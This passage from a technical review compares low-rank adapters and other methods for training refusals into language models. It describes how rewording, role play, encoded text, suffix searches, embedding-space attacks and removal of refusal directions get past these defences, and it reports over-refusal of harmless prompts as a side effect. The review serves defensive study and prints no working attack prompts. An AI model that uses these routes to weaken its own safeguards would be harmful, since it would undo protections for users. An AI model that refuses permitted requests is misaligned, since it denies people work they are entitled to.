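| Same request, reworded | 0.5 | 0.5u | Harmful answer |
| Harmless request with similar words | 3 | 3u | Over-refusal |

The rewording cuts v·x from 4 to 0.5, so the adapter's correction becomes eight times smaller. The activation x may be as large as before and still contain plenty of evidence of harm, but this adapter responds only to the component along v. Multiplying the correction by eight would restore the refusal, but the model would then also refuse any harmless prompt with a component of 0.5 along v, and there may be many of those.

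A better fix is to change v. If the training set contains plain and reworded harmful requests, along with harmless requests that use similar words, training should favour a v that responds to what the harmful requests have in common. If it contains only plain harmful requests and unrelated harmless ones, a v that responds to the vocabulary of the plain requests can reduce the training error just as well. The choice of examples contributes more to this problem than low rank does.

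Real adapters are more complicated. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an adapter on seven matrices in each makes 224 corrections, and the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Between corrections, the model rescales the activations and applies nonlinear functions, so making the push eight times smaller may leave the reply unchanged or reverse it. The original model usually contributes some refusal too. At higher rank, each correction is a sum of several such terms, and one of them could respond to the rewording, though training only on plain requests doesn't make that likely.

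Coalson and Hong measured an 83% (about sixfold) fall in activation along the refusal direction, so large drops do happen in real models. But that direction corresponds to u in the toy example, not v.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Training can also be narrow in which part of the reply it affects. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a reply that starts with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. An attacker who can make the reply start like a helpful answer instead may get the rest of that answer. This weakness is called shallow alignment. Nguyen and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues (2025) with defining it as safety that an attacker can bypass within the first few tokens.

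Supervised fine-tuning on refusals can easily produce a model that refuses only at the start of a response. During training, the model predicts each token of the refusal from the correct tokens before it, so it never learns to recover from a bad start. An adapter trained on 80 requests and eight short refusals, like the one in *Before Retrieval Begins*, is trained repeatedly to open with a refusal but never to stop partway through a harmful answer.

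One remedy is to train on replies that start to comply and then refuse, which teaches the model to refuse at later positions. Coalson and Hong tested a version of this training, as a comparison for their own method, on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights. The average success rate across six jailbreaks fell from 28.4% to 11.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were on Gemma 2 9B, where the rate fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. The average for the other four models after training was 4.0%.

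Gemma 2 9B also refused no more harmless prompts than before, so the training may have had little effect on it. In Llama 3 8B, attack success fell from 10.9% to 2.2%, but over-refusal on 50 XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Qwen 2.5 14B had no such increase, and most of the attacks almost stopped working on it, but an automated search for adversarial suffixes still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 46% before. Learning to refuse at later positions evidently does not replace the ability to recognise unfamiliar attacks. However, Coalson and Hong were testing a rival to their own method, and a version tuned to each model might do better.

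### Training several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed alignment, tries to give the model backups. It works in rounds:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Remove all the listed directions from the activations on harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway.
4. On harmless prompts, leave the activations alone and penalise any departure from the original model's predictions.

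After up to ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse. The training set had 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, mostly with replies the model wrote itself. Using the model's own replies seems to help. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about half as often after training on them as after training on ready-made replies. This may be relevant to developers who train adapters on a few stock refusals.

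Average attack success across the five fail-closed models fell to 1.6%. Three of the six attacks were adaptive, meaning they were optimised against each defended model. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, did almost as well at 2.1%, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The fail-closed models complied with more harmless prompts, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6%.

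That average makes the over-refusal results look better than they are, because half of it comes from ordinary instructions that hardly any model refuses. On XSTest alone, average over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. Coalson and Hong also trained on 200 of XSTest's safe prompts and tested on the other 50, so over-refusal might be higher on borderline prompts from another source.

Coalson and Hong also tried the method with LoRA, at rank 128 in all the linear layers, which trains about 5% as many weights as the model contains. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, attack success and general accuracy were within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning. Compliance with harmless prompts was higher with LoRA, at 97.2% versus 95.2% for Llama and 94.4% versus 86.1% for Gemma. They suggest that training fewer weights may limit side effects.

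This is good evidence that a low-rank update can hold several refusal mechanisms, but the LoRA comparison averages only four of the six attacks. One of the two omitted attacks disguises the request by reordering its text. It still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fully fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, far more often than any other attack on that model. The LoRA comparison also used rank 128, eight times the rank of the 160-example adapter in *Before Retrieval Begins*. Coalson and Hong trained Qwen 2.5 14B only with LoRA and tested it against all six attacks, whose average success rate fell from 28.5% to 1.1%.

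To check whether the directions act as backups, Coalson and Hong removed them one after another from Llama 3 8B. Attack success was still only 1% with all ten removed. When they changed the training so that each round removed only the newest direction, attack success in the same test rose to 97%. The difference is large, but the test closely resembles the original training, whose last round also removed all ten directions. The attacks weakened the first five directions unevenly, by 10–58%, and never suppressed all five together. The other five were barely active on any prompt, so the model probably uses fewer than ten refusal directions. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that their measurements don't capture.

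### Refreshing the attacks during training

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) trains chat models on new attacks generated throughout training, an approach that helped image classifiers. It keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and updates some of them against the current model at every training step. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one R2D2 run for 500 steps as it trained a rank-64 adapter on the attention matrices of Mistral 7B.

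They measured attack success using both a fixed set of prompts and attacks regenerated against each version of the model. They also had people grade the model's answers to 60 harmless requests.

| Measure | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Success of regenerated suffix attacks | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Success of regenerated evolutionary attacks | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
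| Over-refusal, XSTest | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless requests answered at least partly | 0% | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| Harmless requests answered fully | 0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

At step 50 the model blocked every attack because it refused everything. As it became useful again, attacks started to work again, and testing with only the fixed prompts greatly understated how often they succeeded. At step 250, the fixed attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, while a regenerated suffix attack succeeded about twelve times as often.

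R2D2 probably didn't cause the low share of full answers. After 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on chat data with an adapter of the same size, the same base model fully answered only 21.7% of the requests. That model over-refused just 7.6% of XSTest prompts, but the fixed attacks succeeded against it 57.8% of the time. Its training data contained no adversarial examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether R2D2 works better than a simpler refusal adapter.

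Lan and colleagues also tracked the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts. Through step 100 it was in layer 23 or 24, and by step 250 it had moved to layer 0, the earliest. Training didn't add many new directions, although the adapter's rank of 64 left room for them. The effective rank, which measures how many directions the differences between harmful and harmless activations occupy, stayed near 1.24 throughout. Lan and colleagues warn that this measure can't count separate refusal mechanisms, but it showed no sign of the backup mechanisms that Coalson and Hong deliberately trained for.

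A large change inside the model does not mean the model is more robust. By step 500, the main directions had rotated by up to 43° under R2D2 and up to 53° under ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning left the model much more vulnerable to the fixed attacks.

When Lan and colleagues removed the three main directions at the selected layer from the step-500 model, it refused more, which doesn't fit the simple account of a direction that produces refusal. The fixed attacks stopped working, over-refusal rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, and the share of harmless requests with a full answer fell from 25% to 3.3%. At step 50, the same kind of removal eliminated the refusals, but every graded reply to a harmless request was empty or nonsense. In this model, the directions that control refusal also seem to be involved in the ability to answer at all. The study covers one model with one random seed,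 so other adapters may behave differently.

### Training methods and attack classes

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether different ways of training refusals produce different internal mechanisms, and whether those mechanisms predict which attacks will work. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the same three kinds of safety training as Gemma 2 9B. One kind used good replies, another used written reasoning, and the third used preference pairs (ORPO).

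To find the parts responsible for refusal, they ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation of one component with its value on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model shifted between refusing and complying. The components were feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and attention heads. A refusal circuit is the set of components with a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues then compared the circuits with attack success on seven kinds of StrongREJECT prompt, including plain requests, role play and other framings, and encoded text:

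| Model and training | Main parts of the refusal circuit | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, good replies | One attention head, which works against refusal | Role play 65%, another framing 57%, several others 20–30% |
| Llama, written reasoning | A late feedforward layer | Framings, 10–17% |
| Llama, ORPO | Several feedforward layers | Almost none |
| Gemma, good replies | Spread evenly | Framings, 50–60% |
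| Gemma, written reasoning | A few feedforward layers | Two framings, about 20% |
| Gemma, ORPO | Spread evenly | None |
| Qwen, all three methods | Feedforward layers | Mainly encoded or altered text, up to 18% with ORPO |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that circuits concentrated in attention heads are vulnerable to framing attacks because those heads are sensitive to wording, while Qwen's reliance on feedforward layers makes it vulnerable to encoded text. The Llama results fit this explanation quite well, but the Gemma results don't. Training Gemma on good replies and training it with ORPO both produced evenly spread circuits, yet framing attacks worked more than half the time on one version and never on the other. Llama's reasoning-trained version also relied on a feedforward layer but didn't share Qwen's particular weakness to encoded text. Qwen was already very vulnerable to encoded text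 before the safety training, with attack success rates above 70%, so the weakness may come more from the original model than from its refusal circuit.

The training data also differed. The ORPO models learned from a separately assembled set of 11,179 prompts, and the others from 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless. Some of the difference in refusals may therefore come from the data.

Each attack class had only 60 prompts. The 95% interval for Llama's 65% under role play runs from about 52% to 76%, so the contrast with ORPO is real. Smaller differences are doubtful, and even zero successes in 60 trials is compatible with a true success rate of 6%. Nguyen and colleagues describe their results by attack class as preliminary. They also found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance when they ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions.

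In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the reasoning-trained Gemma at the layers where that direction was strongest. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 36.0% to 17.2%, with no loss of accuracy on a 200-question sample of MMLU. In Llama trained on good replies, adding the direction at half the strength used on Gemma cut accuracy on those questions from 35.5% to zero. An adapter that pushes hard along the refusal direction might therefore leave one model's accuracy intact and destroy another's.

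None of these models used an adapter, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of low-rank adaptation on refusal circuits to future work. Coalson and Hong's LoRA results show that an adapter can match full fine-tuning in attack success, but two models can refuse equally often through different internal mechanisms.

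## Adapters trained on examples of refusal

Many refusal adapters learn only from examples. A developer pairs harmful prompts with safe replies and trains the adapter to make the model give those replies, without looking for a refusal direction or deciding how the activations should change. In published tests, this can cut the attack success rate to a few percent with little loss of general ability. But many of the attacks in those tests resemble the training examples, and researchers don't always measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

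### Collecting prompts and replies

SafeEdit is a typical training set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. They had GPT-4 write 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, such as illegal activity and privacy. They also assembled 48 jailbreak templates, each with a gap for a question, taking some from websites and papers and writing others by hand. The training split combines 270 questions with 15 templates to make 4,050 prompts.

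Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each prompt with an apology, a refusal and a reason. They got the unsafe replies from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that usually complied. They ran a classifier over the safe replies and rewrote by hand any that it flagged.

The instruction used to generate SafeEdit's refusals gave GPT-4 a set apology to start with, so most of them probably open the same way. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on 8 and on 16 different refusal openings. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 openings and up to 37.5 with 16. More varied openings may therefore make refusals harder to disable by changing the model's internals, though this comparison did not test new jailbreak prompts.

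### Two losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the safe reply:

SFT loss = −log P(safe reply | prompt)

P is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the reply, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that reply word for word. The loss does not include the unsafe reply.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both replies and compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. If the gain of a reply is the increase in its log probability since training began, then

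DPO loss = −log σ(β × [gain of safe reply − gain of unsafe reply])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start both gains are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the safe reply's log probability by 5 and lowers the unsafe one's by 15. The loss falls to 0.13. It would also fall to 0.13 if the safe reply dropped by 5 and the unsafe one by 25. DPO rewards the gap between the two replies, and it can succeed on the training pairs while making the safe reply less likely than before. The push also weakens as the gap grows. In this example it is already about a quarter of its initial strength.

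The losses are the same for an adapter as for full fine-tuning.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Mou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 4,000 SafeEdit examples, using both losses and both kinds of fine-tuning. For full fine-tuning they also tried adding 12,000 general examples to protect the model's other abilities. They tested the models on three sets of jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. These are the results for Qwen on two of those sets, on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o graded out of 10:

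| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, SG-Bench | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 36.63% | 71.2% | 7.65 |
| SFT, all weights, refusals only | 0.05% | 0.08% | 60.4% | 6.64 |
| SFT, all weights, general data added | 16.25% | 2.26% | 61.4% | 6.80 |
| SFT, LoRA, refusals only | 7.80% | 0.85% | 70.2% | 7.64 |
| DPO, all weights, refusals only | 15.95% | 1.40% | 66.4% | 7.64 |
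| DPO, all weights, general data added | 29.95% | 10.46% | 69.2% | 7.66 |
| DPO, LoRA, refusals only | 29.40% | 15.11% | 71.6% | 7.71 |

Full SFT on refusals stopped nearly every attack, but the model solved 54 fewer maths problems out of 500. With LoRA it solved 5 fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. LoRA also did better on every measure than full SFT with general data, the usual way of limiting the damage.

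The pattern was much the same in the other models, though the loss of capability varied somewhat. SFT with LoRA cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 0.45% in Llama and from 56.7% to 7.15% in Mistral. Mistral's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 56.8% to 53.4%. In a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights, attack success fell from 29.55% to 6.10% and the maths score from 74.8% to 71.0%.

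These results are good evidence that an adapter can stop attacks with little loss of the model's ability, but weaker evidence that LoRA beats full fine-tuning in general. Each row is one training run at one stopping point. Full fine-tuning reduced successful attacks further than LoRA did, and a shorter run of it might have kept more of the model's ability while still stopping most attacks. Mou and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which is reasonable, and never trained an adapter on the mixture with general data.

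DPO with LoRA was much weaker. It preserved the maths score, but nearly three quarters of the WildJailbreak attacks that had succeeded before still worked. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights less than SFT did, which fits both results. However, their full DPO runs made one pass over the data, while full SFT runs at the same learning rate made three, and the LoRA runs may have differed in the same way. The unsafe replies also came from another company's model, and lowering the probability of text that Qwen would rarely write may not teach it much. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORPO, a preference method that also includes a supervised term, was the most effective of the three kinds of training they tested. The weak result probably reflects this use of DPO rather than preference learning as a whole.

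### Adding a patch after each round of attacks

Red-teamers seldom find every weakness at once, so a developer may need to patch the same model repeatedly. Mou and colleagues imitated this by splitting the 15 SafeEdit templates into three groups and adding one group per round:

| Attack success on WildJailbreak, SFT with LoRA | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All templates at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
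| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.05% | 32.55% | 21.70% | 14.55% | 7.80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30% | 10.80% | 5.75% | 1.50% | 0.45% |

The models mostly kept their general ability. Qwen's maths score fell by one point, and Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.16. Mou and colleagues compared the adapters with three rounds of full DPO fine-tuning, which lowered Llama's MMLU score by about ten points. The adapters lowered it by less than one. The two methods differ in both the loss function and the kind of fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which difference accounts for the smaller drop.

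In the first round, training on a third of the templates cut Qwen's attack success by only 19%, so learning to resist a few attacks did not make the model resistant in general. The later rounds may have helped because they added new kinds of attack or just because they added more training. Three rounds on the same group of templates would have separated the two explanations. The tests on general jailbreak sets also can't show whether the later patches weakened resistance to the attacks in the first group.

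### How new the test attacks were

Mou and colleagues claim a strong defence against "unseen" jailbreaks. The test prompts came from different collections from the training prompts, so their exact wording was probably new in most cases, but they often used kinds of attack that were already in the training data.

The clearest case is *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), which applies six jailbreak techniques, two of them forms of role play, to each of 1,442 harmful requests. Mou, Zhang and Ye all later worked on the adapter study. Wang and colleagues put 38 of SafeEdit's 48 templates in a pretence class that includes role play, so at least five of the 15 training templates must be in that class, and a typical selection would have about 12. SG-Bench and SafeEdit also both cite Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* as a source of attacks. Wang and colleagues identify the training templates only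 by number, so exact duplicates between the two collections remain possible.

WildJailbreak is a more independent test because its prompts are based on tactics seen in real chatbot conversations. But in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) describe it as also dominated by long, role-play-style prompts. Without separate results for each technique, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from attacks unlike those in SafeEdit.

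The effect may weaken as attacks differ more from the training data. In Qwen, SFT with LoRA cut attack success by 98% on SG-Bench and by 81% on WildJailbreak. The gap was wider for full SFT on mixed data in Llama, which cut attack success by 71% on SG-Bench but only 16% on WildJailbreak, from 18.3% to 15.3%.

Wang and colleagues separated new questions from new attacks more cleanly, but with a much narrower update. As one of their baselines, they trained a single feedforward layer of Llama 2 7B on one jailbreak prompt at a time. The share of replies that failed the safety check fell from 53% to 3% for new questions in the same template, but only from 79% to 61% for new questions in a different template, a retained effect of about 0.24. An adapter trained on 15 templates should do better than an update from a single example, but the experiment shows that a model can easily learn to recognise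 the template instead of the harmful request.

Mou and colleagues didn't report over-refusal for their adapters. WildJailbreak's 2,210 test prompts include 210 harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks, which would have made a good test. Every WildJailbreak rate in the paper is a multiple of 0.05%, which is consistent with using only the 2,000 harmful prompts. The adapted Qwen's MT-Bench score shows that it still answers ordinary requests, but a model could get the same score while refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak.

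None of the attackers was adaptive, and Mou and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless look-alikes in a similar experiment, and it was severe. Their main aim was to choose better training prompts. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times, and let three judge models vote on every answer. The share of harmful answers measured how hard the prompt was for that model:

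hardness = harmful answers ÷ 64

They kept only the 2,388 prompts with a hardness strictly between 0 and 1. If the model never fails on a prompt, there is little to correct, and if it always fails, there is no safe answer to train on. For each kept prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the target, so they needed no refusals from another model.

They then trained rank-16 adapters for the query and value matrices of the attention layers. They trained one on the hardest half of the prompts, which the model had failed on at least 6 times out of 64, and another on a random half. They trained two more on the same prompts alternating with an equal number of look-alikes, which use the same framings, such as role play, but make harmless requests.

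| Training of Llama 3 8B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardMix | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

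When training included no look-alikes (harmless prompts that resemble a jailbreak), the model refused most look-alikes and about a third of plain harmless prompts. An adapter trained for as long on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal of look-alikes only to 32.4%, so the refusal data caused most of the increase. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, refused even more after training on its own hardest prompts, rejecting 90.0% of look-alikes and 55.1% of plain harmless prompts.

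This casts some doubt on the adapters that Mou and colleagues trained, because they too used only harmful prompts in jailbreak form, with no harmless examples. Their refusals and base models were different, and the high MT-Bench scores suggest less over-refusal of ordinary requests than Gupta and colleagues found. But some of the fall in attack success may well come from the adapters refusing anything that looks like a familiar jailbreak template.

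Mixing in the look-alikes repaired part of the damage, but each mixed adapter also let more attacks through, so Gupta and colleagues overstate the result when they call the mixed adapters strictly better tradeoffs. With look-alikes mixed in, training on the hardest half of the prompts stopped more attacks than training on a random half, but it also made the model refuse 49% of the look-alikes instead of 30%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of difficulty teaches finer distinctions. The 19-point gap is too large to put down to sampling, even with only about 210 look-alikes in the test. But Gupta and colleagues used a single random seed, so a second run could give a different gap.

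All the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, so the first column of the table shows results on familiar attacks. WildGuardMix is a somewhat better test of unfamiliar attacks, although several people helped create both datasets. On WildGuardMix, the mixed adapters barely helped the 8B model. Its attack success rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half and 4.4% after training on the random half. The low starting rate left little room for improvement. The 3B model started at 6.5%, and the mixed adapter trained on the hardest half reduced that to 1.8%.

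### Rank-1 adapters for reasoning models

Safety training often makes reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, worse at maths and coding. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this with very small adapters. They trained three open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on direct harmful requests. Each target reply had one short thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal.

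Rank-1 adapters trained on the feedforward layers for ten passes over the data reached about the same level of safety as full fine-tuning for five. They also kept most of the original model's performance on competition maths, science questions and coding. The 14B model lost a little on the coding tests, and the 7B model sometimes improved.

To find the smallest update that would work, they varied the adapter on the 14B model:

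- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best tradeoff between safety and maths, and close to the best between safety and science.
- **Modules.** Adding the attention matrices to the feedforward ones made little difference. Each feedforward block has three matrices, and adapting only the one called the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, or better on coding. Adapting only one of the others worked less well.
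- **Layers.** With 16 of the 48 layers adapted, layers 17–32 gave a better tradeoff than layers 5–20 or 25–40. The middle layers nearly matched an adapter on all 48.

The researchers saved the model after every pass through the training data, then used the test results to pick the saved versions with the best tradeoffs for comparison. Small differences between settings are therefore unreliable, especially on the maths test, a competition paper with only 30 problems.

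More importantly for durability, the safety tests contained no jailbreaks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used StrongREJECT's 310 harmful requests and another set, BeaverTails. They left out jailbreak benchmarks because they think stopping jailbreaks usually requires other defences, such as input filters. A rank-1 adapter can evidently teach a reasoning model to refuse plain harmful requests, but it may do nothing against disguised ones.

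The title overstates the paper's claims in another way too. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2 1.5B, a small model without the reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on four ordinary chat models, so the absence of reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2 1.5B is much smaller than those four models, and the two studies used different training data and different tests of usefulness.

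### Why adapters may do less damage

Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why their adapters do little harm to the model's other abilities. A weight matrix amplifies some input directions more than others, and singular value decomposition ranks these directions by strength. The team took the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and the eight strongest of the update, then calculated the dot product of every pair. A value of 0 means that two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means that they are identical. In the matrices with the most overlap, the largest value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that the update should not interfere with the original matrix if the two mainly amplify different input directions.

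Some evidence supports this. Adapters trained on code and finance overlapped more with the original directions and did more damage to general ability. SFT with LoRA also changed the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though the LoRA updates were larger in most layers.

But chance alone would produce small overlaps. Most of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B take 4,096 numbers as input. Two random directions in a space that large have a dot product of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such products is usually about 0.04. That maximum would be somewhat higher in the matrices with the most overlap, which are the ones Mou and colleagues report. So a value below 0.1 doesn't show that the adapter found special directions for safety. The high overlap under full fine-tuning is more surprising.

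Eight directions are also only a small part of what a matrix does. The paper's derivation strictly requires an update perpendicular to every input direction the matrix responds to, but a square weight matrix normally responds at least a little to all input directions, so no update can meet that requirement.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman got less clear-cut results with other measures of overlap. LoRA updates usually overlapped less with the original weights than full updates did, but sometimes only slightly. When they removed the part of an adapter that overlapped with the original matrix's 64 strongest input and output directions, the model became less safe, and they had to strengthen the rest of the adapter to compensate. The overlapping part had evidently contributed to the model's safety. With the adapter changed this way, reasoning improved on some tests but not on others.

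They also offer a theory, based on a simplified linear model, of when a low-rank update should preserve earlier abilities. Roughly,

loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − r_new) ÷ d_old

Here r is the adapter's rank, r_new is the rank the new task needs, d_old measures how many directions the old task is spread over, and C is the loss from always predicting zero. The bound applies when r is at least r_new. If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, the surplus rank is 15. An old ability spread over 118.5 directions could lose at most about 13% of C, but one spread over 15.5 could lose almost everything. The theory assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular inputs, so it can't explain why the inputs would be perpendicular.

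Both explanations concern damage to other abilities. An update could be perfectly orthogonal to the original weights and still change the model's behaviour only on the templates in its training set.

### Rank and placement

Mou and colleagues also varied the rank of their adapters and found only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the safety improvement, and very low ranks harmed general ability slightly more. Their 14B model did best at rank 16. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best results at rank 1, but they used plain harmful requests.

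Neither comparison isolates the effect of rank, because the multiplier α/r changes with it. Both papers report an α of 16. If the researchers kept α at 16 for every rank, a rank-1 adapter had 16 times the multiplier of a rank-16 one. High-rank adapters may have looked weaker only because training changed them less. A fair comparison would adjust α or the learning rate at each rank and repeat every run with several seeds.

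No published study seems to train adapters on examples of refusal and then test them on families of attack left out of training. Mou and colleagues come closest, since they tested on jailbreak collections other than SafeEdit, but many of those attacks were of familiar kinds and none adapted to the model. Coalson and Hong used rank-128 adapters and got good results against adaptive attacks, but they also deliberately trained several refusal directions, which may matter more than the rank.

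The evidence on where to place adapters is just as limited. Xue and Mirzasoleiman favour the middle layers and the up projection, based on plain requests to one 14B model. Gupta and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and stopped most WildJailbreak attacks, so adapting the feedforward layers isn't essential against familiar jailbreaks. By contrast, the choice of training examples had large effects in their comparison, which kept the rank and placement fixed.

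## Adapters trained on internal activations or on consistency

An adapter trained on example refusals may learn to refuse certain templates instead of harmful requests. Some researchers try to avoid this by training on the model's activations, which may stay much the same however an attacker words a request. Others pair each plain harmful request with a disguised version and train the model to treat both alike. The first published results for these methods were mostly very good. But circuit breakers, the oldest method with a long record of outside testing, later failed completely against stronger attackers, so there is reason for some caution about the newer results.

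### Circuit breakers

There are many ways to ask for a harmful answer, but a model presumably has to represent the harmful content internally to write it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a low-rank adapter to disrupt that representation. The harmful training set contained requests and harmful replies written by a model without safety training. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and safe prompts that look unsafe, plus some refusals when they trained Llama 3.

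Each training step works like this:

1. Run harmful text through the original model and the adapted one, and compare their activations at two layers (10 and 20).
2. Penalise the adapted model if its activations still point in the original direction.
3. Run harmless text through both models and penalise any difference between their activations.
4. Update the adapter to reduce a weighted sum of the two penalties.

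The penalties are

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between original and new activations)

retain loss = length of (original activation − new activation)

If the adapter turns a harmful activation by 60°, the rerouting loss falls from 1 to 0.5. At 90° it reaches zero, and turning further doesn't lower it. The retain loss starts with a weight of zero and ends with the same weight as the rerouting loss, so the adapter first learns to disrupt the model's processing of harmful text and is then penalized more and more for changing how it processes harmless text. Training took 150 updates of 16 examples each.

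Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. A model with circuit breakers may refuse or start writing nonsense, and Zou and colleagues counted both when they measured over-refusal.

The harmful training examples contained no jailbreaks, so every attack in the tests was new to the models. Across plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Llama's score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell only from 8.05 to 8.00, but the model refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users, up from 2.2%.

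Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model trained with R2D2, which generates new attacks throughout training. Attacks of the kind used in that training succeeded 7.8% of the time, but two attacks that reword the request succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time. The same two attacks succeeded 23.3% and 17.5% of the time against the Mistral model with circuit breakers. This looked like good evidence that training on activations carries over to new attacks better than training on attacks does.

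The protection carried over less well to new kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues trained separate adapters on six categories of harmful text. Each adapter worked best on its own category, and its protection against the others depended on how similar they were to that category. An adapter trained on a broad category such as illegal activities protected better against the other categories than one trained only on cybercrime. A developer who trains on a narrow set of harmful text could therefore get a model that resists many attacks on some subjects and few on others.

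Later attacks were far more successful. In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reported that a stronger embedding-space attack, which changes the numbers that represent the prompt instead of its words, succeeded against the circuit-breaker models 100% of the time. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success on HarmBench with their adaptive attacker.

Zou and colleagues had run their own embedding-space attack, which they considered unrealistically strong, and it succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama 3. The rate was evidently low more because the search was weak than because the defence was strong. If attack success after training is 100%, the relative drop can't be above zero, whatever the undefended model scored, so the retained effect of circuit breakers against those two attackers was zero at best.

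The original results still have some value. Someone who copies a known jailbreak from a website would probably fail against a model with circuit breakers, and running an embedding-space test requires the model's weights. But working on activations did not make the defence independent of the attack. The adapter learned to disrupt the activations produced by the harmful examples in its training data. An attacker who searches hard enough can presumably reach a harmful answer through activations that those examples didn't cover.

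### Latent adversarial training

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed searching during training for activations that expose a model's weaknesses. R2D2 also searches for weaknesses during training, but it looks for prompts. Latent adversarial training changes the activations directly, which is easier because activations, unlike words, vary continuously.

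For refusals, a training step might look like this:

1. Run a harmful prompt through the model and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Search for a small change δ to those activations that makes a refusal as unlikely as possible.
3. Keep δ in place and update the weights so that the model refuses anyway.
4. Train on harmless prompts too, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

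As a formula, the loss on a harmful prompt is

max over δ of −log P(refusal | prompt, activations + δ), with the length of δ at most ε

Training changes the weights to make this maximum smaller. The weights can be those of an adapter or of the whole model.

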